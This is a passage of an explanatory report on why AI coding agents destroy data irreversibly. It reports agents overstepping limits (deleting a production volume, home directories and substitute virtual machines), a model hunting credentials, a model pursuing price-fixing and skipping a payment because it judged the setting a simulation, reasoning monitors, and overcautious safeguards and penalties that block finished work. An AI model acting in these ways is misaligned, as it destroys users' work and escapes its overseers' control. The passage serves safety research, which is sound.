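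Another case in that card is more relevant to irreversibility. The model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search displayed the answer anyway. A "point of no return" feature then became active, and a tool for describing activations produced the phrase "I cannot undo seeing this information". So a model can internally represent something as irreversible. But no data was lost, and the signal appeared after the answer was displayed. Evidence that agents know a deletion cannot be undone would be a similar signal just before the deletion, strong when no copy of the data exists and weak when one does.

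### Pausing before a destructive step

Anthropic also tested which internal states make destructive actions more or less likely. As in its April replays, it had an early version of Mythos Preview continue real coding sessions from just before an irreversible or hard-to-reverse step. This time, the researchers strengthened or weakened particular activation patterns, a method called steering.

Steering the model with patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns associated with frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. Without steering, the same patterns tended to differ between sessions in which the model went on to do damage and similar ones in which it stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that deliberation helps by making the risks more salient to the model.

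This fits the results with written thoughts. A model may know everything it needs to stop itself and still not use that knowledge unless it pauses. However, the sessions included skipped code checks and leaked credentials as well as force-pushes and unrequested deletions, so the effect may not be specific to permanent loss.

Strengthening a signal of danger can make an agent more or less safe. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a feature linked to unsafe code during a session in which the model was hunting for credentials. Amplifying the feature made the model more likely to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Suppressing it also reduced the hunting, because the model no longer thought of that approach. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehavior more frequent. The feature seems to represent both the idea of the dangerous action and its bad reputation, so an observer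 who finds it active can't tell from that alone whether the model will take the action or refuse.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more openly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 does. In the test, a coding agent works in a folder containing a user's protected changes, and a monitor that sees only the agent's reasoning judges whether the agent mishandled them. The monitor did much better with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this to mean that destructive behavior has become easier to observe, not necessarily more common.

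If an agent says what it is about to do, a monitor or user could stop the command in time. An agent that writes "I will delete these files" also can't be excused as unaware that it is deleting them, though it may not know that the files have no other copy. A sentence such as "the user never committed these edits, so nobody can restore them" would show that the agent recognizes the action is irreversible, but OpenAI's test doesn't score that separately.

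### Four explanations

An agent that destroys the only copy of something may not know a relevant fact about the environment, may be mistaken about what it is deleting, may care too little about the loss, or may believe that nothing around it is real.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the environment | The agent becomes careful as soon as it learns that no copy exists | Have the agent look first, or have the harness show it the backups |
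| False belief about the target | The agent's reasoning describes a different folder or database from the one it deletes | Show the full path or contents before the deletion, and restrict where the agent can delete |
| Low weight on the loss | The agent acknowledges that the loss is permanent and goes ahead | Change the training or instructions, or require approval |
| Belief that it is only a test | The agent is more careless in environments that look artificial | Make tests more realistic, and train agents to treat every environment as real |

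Missing facts clearly played a part at PocketOS, since the agent guessed what the deletion would affect. But they are rarely the whole explanation, because the agent could usually have found the facts in seconds, and its failure to look also needs explaining. Supplying the facts doesn't always help either. In the study by Shang and colleagues, the trajectory already contained the relevant information, yet the strongest models showed no sign of noticing the risk in about a fifth of the cases without a safe option.

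The evidence for false beliefs about the target is strongest for the 2026 incidents. In the home-directory deletions, the deletion of 48,000 files and the DataTalks.Club case, the commands would have been harmless on the targets the agents seem to have had in mind. Stronger warnings about permanence would probably not have helped, because the agents had no reason to think the warnings applied.

This explanation doesn't cover the case of the virtual machines at OpenAI, because the agent picked substitutes rather than simply confusing one name with another. It may still have believed the substitutes held nothing of value.

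Models that recognize a danger and proceed anyway may be giving little weight to the potential loss. In the credential hunt, features linked to security risks were active, and so were features linked to persisting after failure. Anthropic speculates that the drive to accomplish the user's goals outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The effect of safety guidelines in the 2025 study is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because guidelines might help an agent notice a risk as well as care about it.

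Pressure can also affect whether agents notice a risk. In one scenario from Shang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to share a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers with a marketing agency. Eight of nine models held back. In a second version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and says they will be unavailable. All nine models shared the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cited privacy law before doing so, so it seems to have recognized the risk but given it too little weight. The seven others that had held back now called the same data routine. The data was just as personal in both versions, though the user's approval arguably made sharing it acceptable.

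There is less evidence that agents lose data because they believe everything is a test. The clearest example of that belief doesn't involve deletion. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 run a vending machine company. According to Anthropic, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. But it refused to commit insurance fraud in the same setting, even though it knew nothing there was real.

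Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 to make it less aware of being evaluated, and its behavior did not change dramatically, which counts against the explanation, at least in the kinds of situations Anthropic tests. In the published incidents, agents were working on live systems, and none of them said in the quoted reasoning that the whole environment was artificial. The PocketOS agent did wrongly assume that it was deleting part of a test system, but an agent can think that one database is disposable while knowing that the company is real.

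These explanations can also combine. An agent under pressure to finish may not check a path, and so may never find out that the path is wrong.

### The matched-backup experiment

The comparison proposed earlier keeps the task, data and commands the same and changes only whether a usable backup exists. With two additions, it could distinguish between these explanations. First, the agent needs a choice between a tempting fix that wipes the project folder and a slower one that preserves it.

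Second, the experimenter should vary how agents learn about the backup. Some would have to find out for themselves, while others would read a plain statement about it just before deciding. This gives four conditions, and each explanation predicts a different pattern across them.

| If this is the main cause | When the agent has to look for a backup | When the agent is told |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts, because the agent doesn't look | Deletes equally often with and without a backup | Deletes less often without one |
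| False belief about the target | Equally often | Equally often, until it sees what it is really deleting |
| Low weight on the loss | About equally often | About equally often, even if it mentions the loss |
| Belief that it is only a test | About equally often | Equally often in an artificial setting, less often in a realistic one |
| None, because the agent recognizes irreversibility and acts on it | Less often without a backup | Less often without one |

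The experimenter would have to rule out several other reasons for a difference. The backup should contain the same fault as the folder, because an agent might wipe the folder simply because restoring an earlier, working copy is a quick repair. The word "backup" might also act as a cue, so the runs without a usable copy should include something similar, such as an archive of a different project. The user's permissions have to be identical in all runs, or the experiment would measure obedience. The commands should run on real files in a sandbox, since a model simulating their output could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

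The log should also record whether the agent looked for a copy and what it wrote before acting. An agent that always chooses the slower fix without looking would be safe, but it wouldn't have recognized anything about this particular folder, and it would waste time whenever the folder was disposable.

Such a study needs a manageable number of runs if agents delete the folder often enough. An experimenter needs about 200 runs per condition, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deletions from 20% with a backup to 10% without one, at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rates were only 2% and 1%, the same test would need about 2,300 runs per condition. The runs should also cover many different projects, because one project might happen to suit a particular model.

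No published study appears to have done this. Shang and colleagues come closest, because they vary six aspects of risk one at a time, including reversibility, which they define to include whether backups exist. They keep the user's request and the agent's earlier steps fixed and edit the surrounding context, for example by replacing a reversible deletion with a permanent one.

The study still differs from a matched-backup experiment because replacing one kind of deletion with another changes the command as well as the chance of recovery. Each model also writes only its next step, so it can't search for a copy, read the result and then decide. The detailed comparison of changed decisions covers two other aspects, oversight and scale. Removing oversight turned 45 of 86 safe decisions into unsafe ones, and increasing the scale did so for 14 of 78.

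A similar count for reversibility would also need careful interpretation. Deleting a folder may be safe if it has a good backup, but not if it is the only copy. The label could therefore change from safe to unsafe without any change in the agent's behavior, making an agent that ignored backups seem to have become more reckless. The relevant count is how often the agent chose to delete.

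## When a reversible action is worth its extra cost

Reversible recovery steps often take more work than destructive ones, because the agent has to find the fault or make a copy first. The argument for doing this extra work depends on four premises: the agent is unsure what the user still needs, someone may learn more in time to act on it, an irreversible step would make that knowledge useless, and the loss the reversible step prevents outweighs the extra work on average. Any of these can be false, so an agent that always chose the reversible option would sometimes do harm.

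### The value of waiting to learn

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a highway around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Preserving the forests would still let planners build the road later. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made a similar case for leaving wilderness undeveloped. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

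An agent faces the same kind of choice when it finds a folder called `old_runs` on a full disk. Suppose that making room another way would take 40 minutes longer than deleting the folder, but there is a 10% chance that the folder holds results someone needs, which would take 300 minutes to reproduce. The folder's owner knows whether it does, and a reply would take 5 minutes.

| Choice | Minutes gained if nobody needs the folder (90%) | Minutes gained if someone does (10%) | Average |
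|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it now | 40 | −260 | 10 |
| Keep it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 35 | −5 | 31 |

Deleting the folder gains an average of 10 minutes over keeping it, but asking the owner first gains three times as much. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, asking gains an average of 36 minutes, so the option value is 26 minutes. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for business investment, that a business should commit only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. If the full disk had stopped a live service and waiting meant a loss of 30 minutes, the agent should delete the folder.

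The argument holds only if someone can learn something by waiting. In a text on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for all-or-nothing choices, option value can't exceed the value of the information. If the owner of `old_runs` left years ago and nobody else knows what it contains, waiting for a reply gains nothing.

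Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But agents often learn by acting. An agent can usually find out whether any program uses a suspicious folder by renaming the folder and seeing what fails, so the information it would gain from deleting the folder usually isn't a reason to delete it. A planner deciding whether to develop a forest has no equivalent reversible test.

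According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the economic result fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, but holds when information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. Error recovery typically meets the second condition, because learning that a folder matters is most useful to someone who still has it.

### A threshold for small risks

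A simpler rule covers cases in which the agent has to decide with what it knows. Suppose two fixes both clear an error. The destructive one takes *c* minutes and has a probability *p* of causing a loss of *L* minutes of work. The reversible one takes *d* minutes longer and loses nothing. Their average costs are:

destructive fix: *c* + *pL*

reversible fix: *c* + *d*

The reversible fix is therefore better whenever *pL* > *d*, or *p* > *d*/*L*. If the agent could destroy 2,000 minutes of work, about four working days, and the reversible fix takes 5 minutes longer, the threshold for *p* is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. An agent that is 99% sure a folder holds nothing important should still not delete it, because a 1% risk is four times the threshold.

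The threshold varies enormously with what is at stake. These figures are illustrative:

| Possible loss | Threshold if the reversible fix takes 5 minutes longer | Threshold if it takes an hour longer |
|---|---|---|
| Build products, 10 minutes to recreate | 50% | The destructive fix is always better |
| An afternoon's edits, 120 minutes | 4.2% | 50% |
| Several days' work, 2,000 minutes | 0.25% | 3% |
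| A small company's records, 100,000 minutes | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The right level of caution varies across the four rows. In the failed merge described earlier, `git merge --abort` takes no longer than a hard reset, so *d* is practically zero and almost any extra risk of losing the user's edits justifies aborting the merge instead.

The reversible fix may also carry some risk, since an abort can't always reconstruct uncommitted changes. If it causes the same loss with probability *q*, the agent should compare (*p* − *q*)*L* with *d*. The threshold also depends on whose time is used. If a minute of the agent's time is worth a tenth as much as a minute of the user's, the 0.25% threshold falls to 0.025%. But if the reversible fix interrupts the user, *d* includes some of the user's time and the threshold rises.

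### Adding a one-minute check

An agent can often reduce *p* before it decides. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of the cases in which deletion would cause a loss, without false alarms. When it finds a problem, the agent switches to the reversible fix. With the same *L* and *d*, the average extra cost of checking first is:

1 + 0.1*p* × 2,000 + 0.9*p* × 5 = 1 + 204.5*p*

The three terms are the time the check takes, the losses it misses, and the extra time the reversible fix takes when the check finds something. The table compares their total with the alternatives, in minutes per decision.

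| Probability of loss | Delete without checking | Check, then delete if clear | Use the reversible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.25% | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 20 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 100 | 11.2 | 5 |

Deleting outright is best when the risk of loss is below about 0.06%, checking first is best from there to about 2%, and above that the agent should use the reversible fix. At a 5% risk, even a check that finds no problem leaves about a 0.5% chance of loss. That is twice the level at which the reversible fix becomes better than deleting without a further check, so the agent should use the reversible fix.

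A check is much less useful if it repeats the mistake it is supposed to catch. An agent that is in the wrong folder will run `git status` there too, and a clean result won't show whether the folder it is about to delete is safe to remove. The check should therefore use the exact path or identifier in the destructive command. It also has to cover the relevant kind of loss. For example, an empty `git diff` doesn't rule out losing new files.

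### Wrong estimates and thousands of repetitions

Agents can't measure *p* directly, and underestimating it can waste far more time than overestimating it. Suppose the true risk is 2% but the agent believes it is 0.1%. It deletes and loses 40 minutes on average, when the reversible action would have taken only 5 extra minutes. If the true risk is 0.1% and the agent believes it is 2%, it spends 5 minutes to avoid an average loss of 2. The underestimate therefore wastes 35 minutes on average, and the overestimate wastes 3. In general, overestimating the risk never wastes more than *d* per decision, while underestimating it can waste nearly all of *L*.

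An agent that is unsure of the risk should use its average estimate, which can be much higher than its most likely one. If it thinks the risk is probably 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the setup and the risk is 5%, the average is 0.59%, more than twice the threshold. The unlikely case contributes 0.5 percentage points of that average.

Repeating the decision many times doesn't change the threshold, but it makes rare losses nearly certain to occur. The table shows the average totals for 10,000 decisions with the same costs as before.

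| True probability of loss | Always delete | Always check first | Always use the reversible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 minutes, 10 losses | 12,000 minutes, 1 loss | 50,000 minutes, no losses |
| 2% | 400,000 minutes, 200 losses | 51,000 minutes, 20 losses | 50,000 minutes, no losses |

At a risk of 0.1%, always deleting takes less total time than always using the reversible fix, although somebody will almost certainly lose four days of work. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on who bears it. A company repeating the task on its own files can weigh the lost days against the time it saves, but a user who loses four days gains nothing from the minutes saved for thousands of strangers. The average is also of little use to a company that would not survive a single loss.

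The larger danger is that many copies of one model may share a misjudgment. Ten thousand engineers would probably make different mistakes about a folder, some too cautious and some too bold, but a model that underestimates the risk in a common situation may do so for every user, as in the second row. Checking first is a good default because it comes close to the best result in both rows.

### Penalizing lost possibilities

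Before language models ran commands on people's computers, researchers studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries tasks and receives rewards that make successful behavior more likely. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room gets the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything the robot might break.

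Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline state

The designer chooses β, the weight on the penalty. It should be high enough that the robot walks around the vase, but low enough that a cooking robot still breaks eggs for an omelette.

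To measure deviation, Krakovna and colleagues use reachability, which describes how easily an agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, a policy is a way of choosing actions, and E is the average over chance events. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90 and an unreachable state has 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

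The simplest penalty would be 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. It fails because of an old objection to preferring reversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, notes that all actions are irreversible in some sense, since nobody can undo the fact that they acted. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push it sideways or down into a corner. After a sideways push, the agent can push the box back, but it ends up in a different place itself. The exact starting state is therefore unreachable after either move, so both receive the maximum penalty. Breaking one vase also receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

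Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many possibilities the agent has lost:

RR(current; baseline) = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

Suppose a system has five states, all within reach if the agent does nothing. With γ = 1, an action that puts one of them out of reach has a penalty of 0.2, and an action that puts three out of reach has a penalty of 0.6. In the box test, pushing the box into the corner rules out far more states than pushing it sideways. Agents trained with this penalty took the safer route, while those trained with the simple penalty did not. So the objection holds against a yes-or-no rule about irreversibility, but not against a rule based on how much an action makes unavailable.

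The method compares all pairs of states, so Krakovna and colleagues could apply it only to small grid worlds. A project folder has far too many possible states to compare this way. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so losing the ability to restore a spelling mistake counts as much as losing the only working version of a program. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

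### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues observed the first two behaviors below in their experiments and describe the one with the car as a possibility. The coding examples are hypothetical.

| Baseline | Behavior it can encourage | Equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it | Reverting a colleague's new commits |
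| The state if the agent had never acted | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back | Restarting a crashed service to complete a task, then stopping it again |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Spilling coffee in a moving car, because the car would have crashed anyway if the driver had done nothing | Discarding data during a migration that would corrupt the data if it stopped halfway |

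The third baseline, stepwise inaction, worked best. In three grid worlds, it avoided the undesirable behaviors when combined with relative reachability or the related measure described next. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

The car example shows why doing nothing isn't always a neutral choice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing an action with a sensible default, such as following the road, but concede that such a default is hard to define for every task. For an agent repairing a half-finished database migration, it might be to complete the current step safely and then stop.

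### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what an action does to the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with almost any goal that involves the machine. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve the ability to do what its designers really want, even if they described it badly. The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

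penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, R is the original reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue nearly every goal for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain. In five grid worlds with 30 randomly generated goals, the full version of AUP avoided every side effect tested. Relative reachability, which used a different baseline and did not penalize gains, failed in two of the five. Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed with AUP's baseline and a penalty for gains, so the results mainly support those two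 choices rather than the use of random goals.

AUP can also make an agent too cautious to finish its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any other goal. The penalty, after scaling, is then 1, and finishing earns a reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. If λ is greater than 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes. An office agent with the same priorities would never send a report, because an unsent report can still be changed.

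*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent can disturb fragile patterns of living cells. The tests used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In the most chaotic of four tasks, the AUP agent's reward was 111% of an ordinary agent's, and its side effects were 39% of the ordinary agent's. In another task, AUP removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it also earned less reward. As the penalty grew, the agent became more conservative and eventually stopped moving.

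### Learning what can be undone

An agent can also learn from experience which actions are reversible. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. One attempts the task and the other tries to return everything to the starting state. Before the first policy acts, the second has to approve the action:

allow action *a* in state *s* only if Q_reset(*s*, *a*) > Q_min

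In the simplest case, Q_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. If that probability is too low, the agent skips the action and resets at once. In a simulated puck-pushing task with a robot arm, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed less than a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

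Eysenbach and colleagues name two limits of their method that matter for real data. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has experienced that state or a similar one. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with a company's only database. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass. For coding agents, a full reset can erase other people's later edits, as in the undo tests described earlier.

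Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, avoid training a separate reset policy. They define an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as:

φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s within K steps after taking a

Reversibility is hard to calculate, so some researchers train a classifier to guess which of two observations came first. The order is obvious for pictures of a whole vase and a broken one, which suggests that the change is irreversible. The classifier can do little better than chance when the pictures show an open door and a closed one.

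One version of the method penalizes actions that seem irreversible, and another rejects them and has the agent choose again. In a grid world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent using the second version reached its goal and never stepped on the grass during training, but it learned more slowly. The penalty version also helped an agent solve every level in a set of 1,000 from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can make a level unsolvable.

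The classifier can mistake an agent's habit for irreversibility. If an agent always visits one room before another, the order is predictable even though the agent could easily go back. This problem would probably be worse with coding agents, since clocks and growing log files reveal the order of almost any two observations. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two other weaknesses. The classifier looks at a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss a long way back, such as the at least 17 moves needed to undo a push in one Sokoban position. It also uses a single threshold for every situation.

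More recently, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) has proposed a way to measure the "cliff" that learning without resets encounters as environments become less reversible.

### Reversibility scores for language-model agents

None of these methods appears to have been used in its original form to train a language-model agent to avoid data loss, but two studies have adapted their ideas. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty modeled on AUP to a coding agent. Their penalty depends on how weaker overseers score each action against a cautious default, not on whether the action is reversible.

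Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, tests whether a proposed tool call is reversible by searching for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The search uses relations between tools that a person wrote down in advance. Exact inverses score highest, compensating steps score lower, and actions with no known way to undo them score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

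They tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but five of the six got worse on retail tasks, where gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Weaker agents usually gained more than stronger ones.

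The threshold rule suggests why the results are mixed. POLAR's decisions depend on how recoverable an action is, but not on how likely it is to be a mistake or how useful it would be. If a customer clearly wants a return that can't be reversed, *p* is close to zero and the agent should process it. A strong agent probably makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the calls POLAR blocks are ones the customer wanted. But the reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the results can't show whether preventing it was worth the failed tasks.

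Most agent benchmarks have the opposite flaw. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Designing for Doubt* that one database test checks only the final contents of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that looked it up. They propose that an agent pause when it lacks information, confirmation or permission. If it can't confirm something, it should make one limited check, then either continue or hand over to a person. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, with 75–92% usability on authorized tasks.

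Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common hazardous actions are. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of hazardous actions and 15% of harmless ones, each prevented loss saves 2,000 minutes, and each needless block wastes 5. The safeguard saves as much time as it wastes when about one action in 2,400 is hazardous. It could easily waste more than it saves if it applied to every command an agent runs, many of which only read files, so it makes much more sense to apply it only to deletions and overwrites.

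### When the irreversible action is right

Waiting can cause permanent losses too. Suppose an agent discovers that someone has published the secret key to a company's cloud account. Revoking the key is normally irreversible, although the company can issue a new one. Revoking it will also break several programs, which will take an hour to repair. The agent could leave the key active while it asks the owner, who usually replies within 30 minutes, but someone could use the key to do permanent damage in that time.

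If there is a 5% chance that an attacker will use the key in that time and cause 10,000 minutes of damage, waiting causes 500 minutes of damage on average. Revoking the key leads to 60 minutes of repairs. The calculation is the same as before, but now the step that keeps options open loses more time on average. Waiting would be worse even if the owner's reply could save the whole hour of repairs. An agent should revoke the key at once and tell the owner if it has permission to do so, and otherwise raise the alarm immediately. A company can avoid the delay of seeking permission by authorizing such revocations in advance.

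Some providers let customers disable a key without deleting it. Disabling the key stops the attacker as quickly as deleting it and can be reversed if the key turns out to be a harmless test key, so the agent should do it first. In general, an agent should look for a reversible alternative that also stops the damage, unlike waiting.

In other cases the purpose of the task is to make a permanent change. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, moving the files to a recoverable archive would not fulfill the request. The agent still needs to confirm that it has the right customer and the right files, because a mistake about either would also be permanent.

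## Training models to avoid unrecoverable loss

An agent repairing an error acts mostly on habits acquired in training, and rarely weighs the probability of a loss against a threshold. OpenAI has described in unusual detail one attempt to change those habits. Since late 2025 it has trained coding models to leave users' edits alone, and scores on a test of this behavior rose from 0.66 to 0.90, then fell to 0.83. The training teaches an agent to protect other people's work, but not to check whether lost work could be recovered.

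### A simulated user who interferes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's models tended to act destructively when they encountered a user's edits. To counter this, OpenAI added a simulated user to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reinforcement learning (RL). The simulated user makes conflicting changes while the agent works on a coding task. For example, the agent might rename a function while the simulated user adds a line to the old version. The model earns a reward for not reverting the user's changes during the run.

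To check the result of this training, OpenAI wrote a test that measures whether a model preserves user changes and avoids destructive actions. Later system cards report each new model's score, where higher is better.

| Model | Card published | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | (earlier model) | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | (earlier model) | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Simulated user in training |
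| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | Extra instructions in the harness |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | Training to undo the agent's own work |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90, later 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | Extra cautious instructions dropped |

The simulated user probably accounts for only part of the rise. The score had already risen by 0.04 between the two models that came before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it rose another 0.05 with the new training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same method and a gain of 0.01.

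The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI kept the simulated user for that model and also added instructions to its command-line harness for the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. A model that follows such instructions will overwrite less, whatever it learned in training. OpenAI hasn't published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex with and without the instructions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from training.

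Small differences between the scores may not be meaningful. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.90 in April to 0.88 in July, when the company reran the test on a newer snapshot of the model.

### Undoing its own work

An agent often has to delete things, for instance when a user says "undo what you did". If the user has also been working in the same folder, the agent has to tell its own changes from the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduces training for this case. After a long run, the agent has to revert its own changes while protecting simulated user work that it hasn't been told about.

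A second test measures how often the agent reverts its own work perfectly and how often the user's work survives. The results for the last model in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | First test: avoids destructive actions | Second test: perfect reversion | Second test: user's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
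| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the second. It had been trained or instructed to leave a user's conflicting edits in place, but that did not help it protect the same kind of edits when the task was to remove something. The two tests are similar, since both involve a user's files in a shared project, so this result is a reason not to expect the first kind of training to carry over to databases or cloud storage.

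Performance improved once OpenAI trained models on the second task as well. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, however, the models improved mostly at cleaning up their own changes. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 and, by this score, still failed to do so in 43% of runs. OpenAI describes these runs as challenging and long, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

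### What the GPT-5.6 scores show

OpenAI gave models before GPT-5.6 extra prompting, in tests and in actual use, to keep them from overwriting things. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without that prompting, hoping the model would stay careful while acting more autonomously. OpenAI also added a stricter score, which counts a run as a success only if the agent solves the task correctly and overwrites nothing it shouldn't.

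GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and both scored 0.44 on the stricter measure. If both scores are shares of the same runs, subtraction gives the sizes of three groups of runs.

| Model | Overwrote something | Overwrote nothing but didn't solve the task | Overwrote nothing and solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
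| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 27% | 41% | 32% |

In every hundred runs, Sol had five more harmful failures than GPT-5.5, five fewer harmless ones, and no more full successes. Some of the runs in the first column may have ended with a correct solution, but a user who lost their edits would hardly count those as successes.

The result would be more favorable to Sol if GPT-5.5 was given the cautious prompt and Sol was not. Sol would then have kept nearly all of the caution without being told to be careful, which was OpenAI's aim. OpenAI doesn't state in the card how it prompted GPT-5.5 for the new comparison. Testing each model with and without the prompt would settle the question. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since a gap of this size would need about 380 runs per model to be statistically significant.

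The stricter score is better in any case, because in more than a third of runs all these models left the user's data alone but didn't solve the task.

### Whose work it is and whether it can come back

Training an agent to preserve user edits teaches it a rule about authorship, roughly "don't destroy what someone else made". The rule is a good one and might have stopped both the agent at PocketOS, which deleted a volume it hadn't created, and the agent that substituted three other virtual machines for the ones the user had named.

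But who made something doesn't determine whether it can be recovered. If a user's edit is already in a commit, overwriting it in the working folder loses nothing, yet a reward for never reverting user changes treats it like the only copy. An agent can also permanently destroy something it made itself, such as the results of a three-day computation, or do something irreversible without overwriting anything, such as sending an email or publishing a password. At DataTalks.Club, the agent was trying to delete duplicates it had created minutes before. That plan would have satisfied the authorship rule, but a state file had changed what the command covered, which caused the disaster.

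The reward, as described, also doesn't account for the size of the loss. It depends on whether the agent reverted the user's changes, so reverting a corrected typo counts the same as reverting a week of work. To weigh a loss, an agent would need to assess how much is at stake and how likely it is that nobody can recover it. No published OpenAI score measures these assessments separately from obedience to the authorship rule.

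### After the July deletions

Within days of GPT-5.6's release, users reported that Codex had deleted their home directories. According to it-daily, OpenAI planned to update the developer instructions that accompany the model and to steer users more firmly towards safer permission settings. OpenAI reportedly also trained the model further, but it doesn't seem to have published what that training involved or any test comparing the model before and after it.

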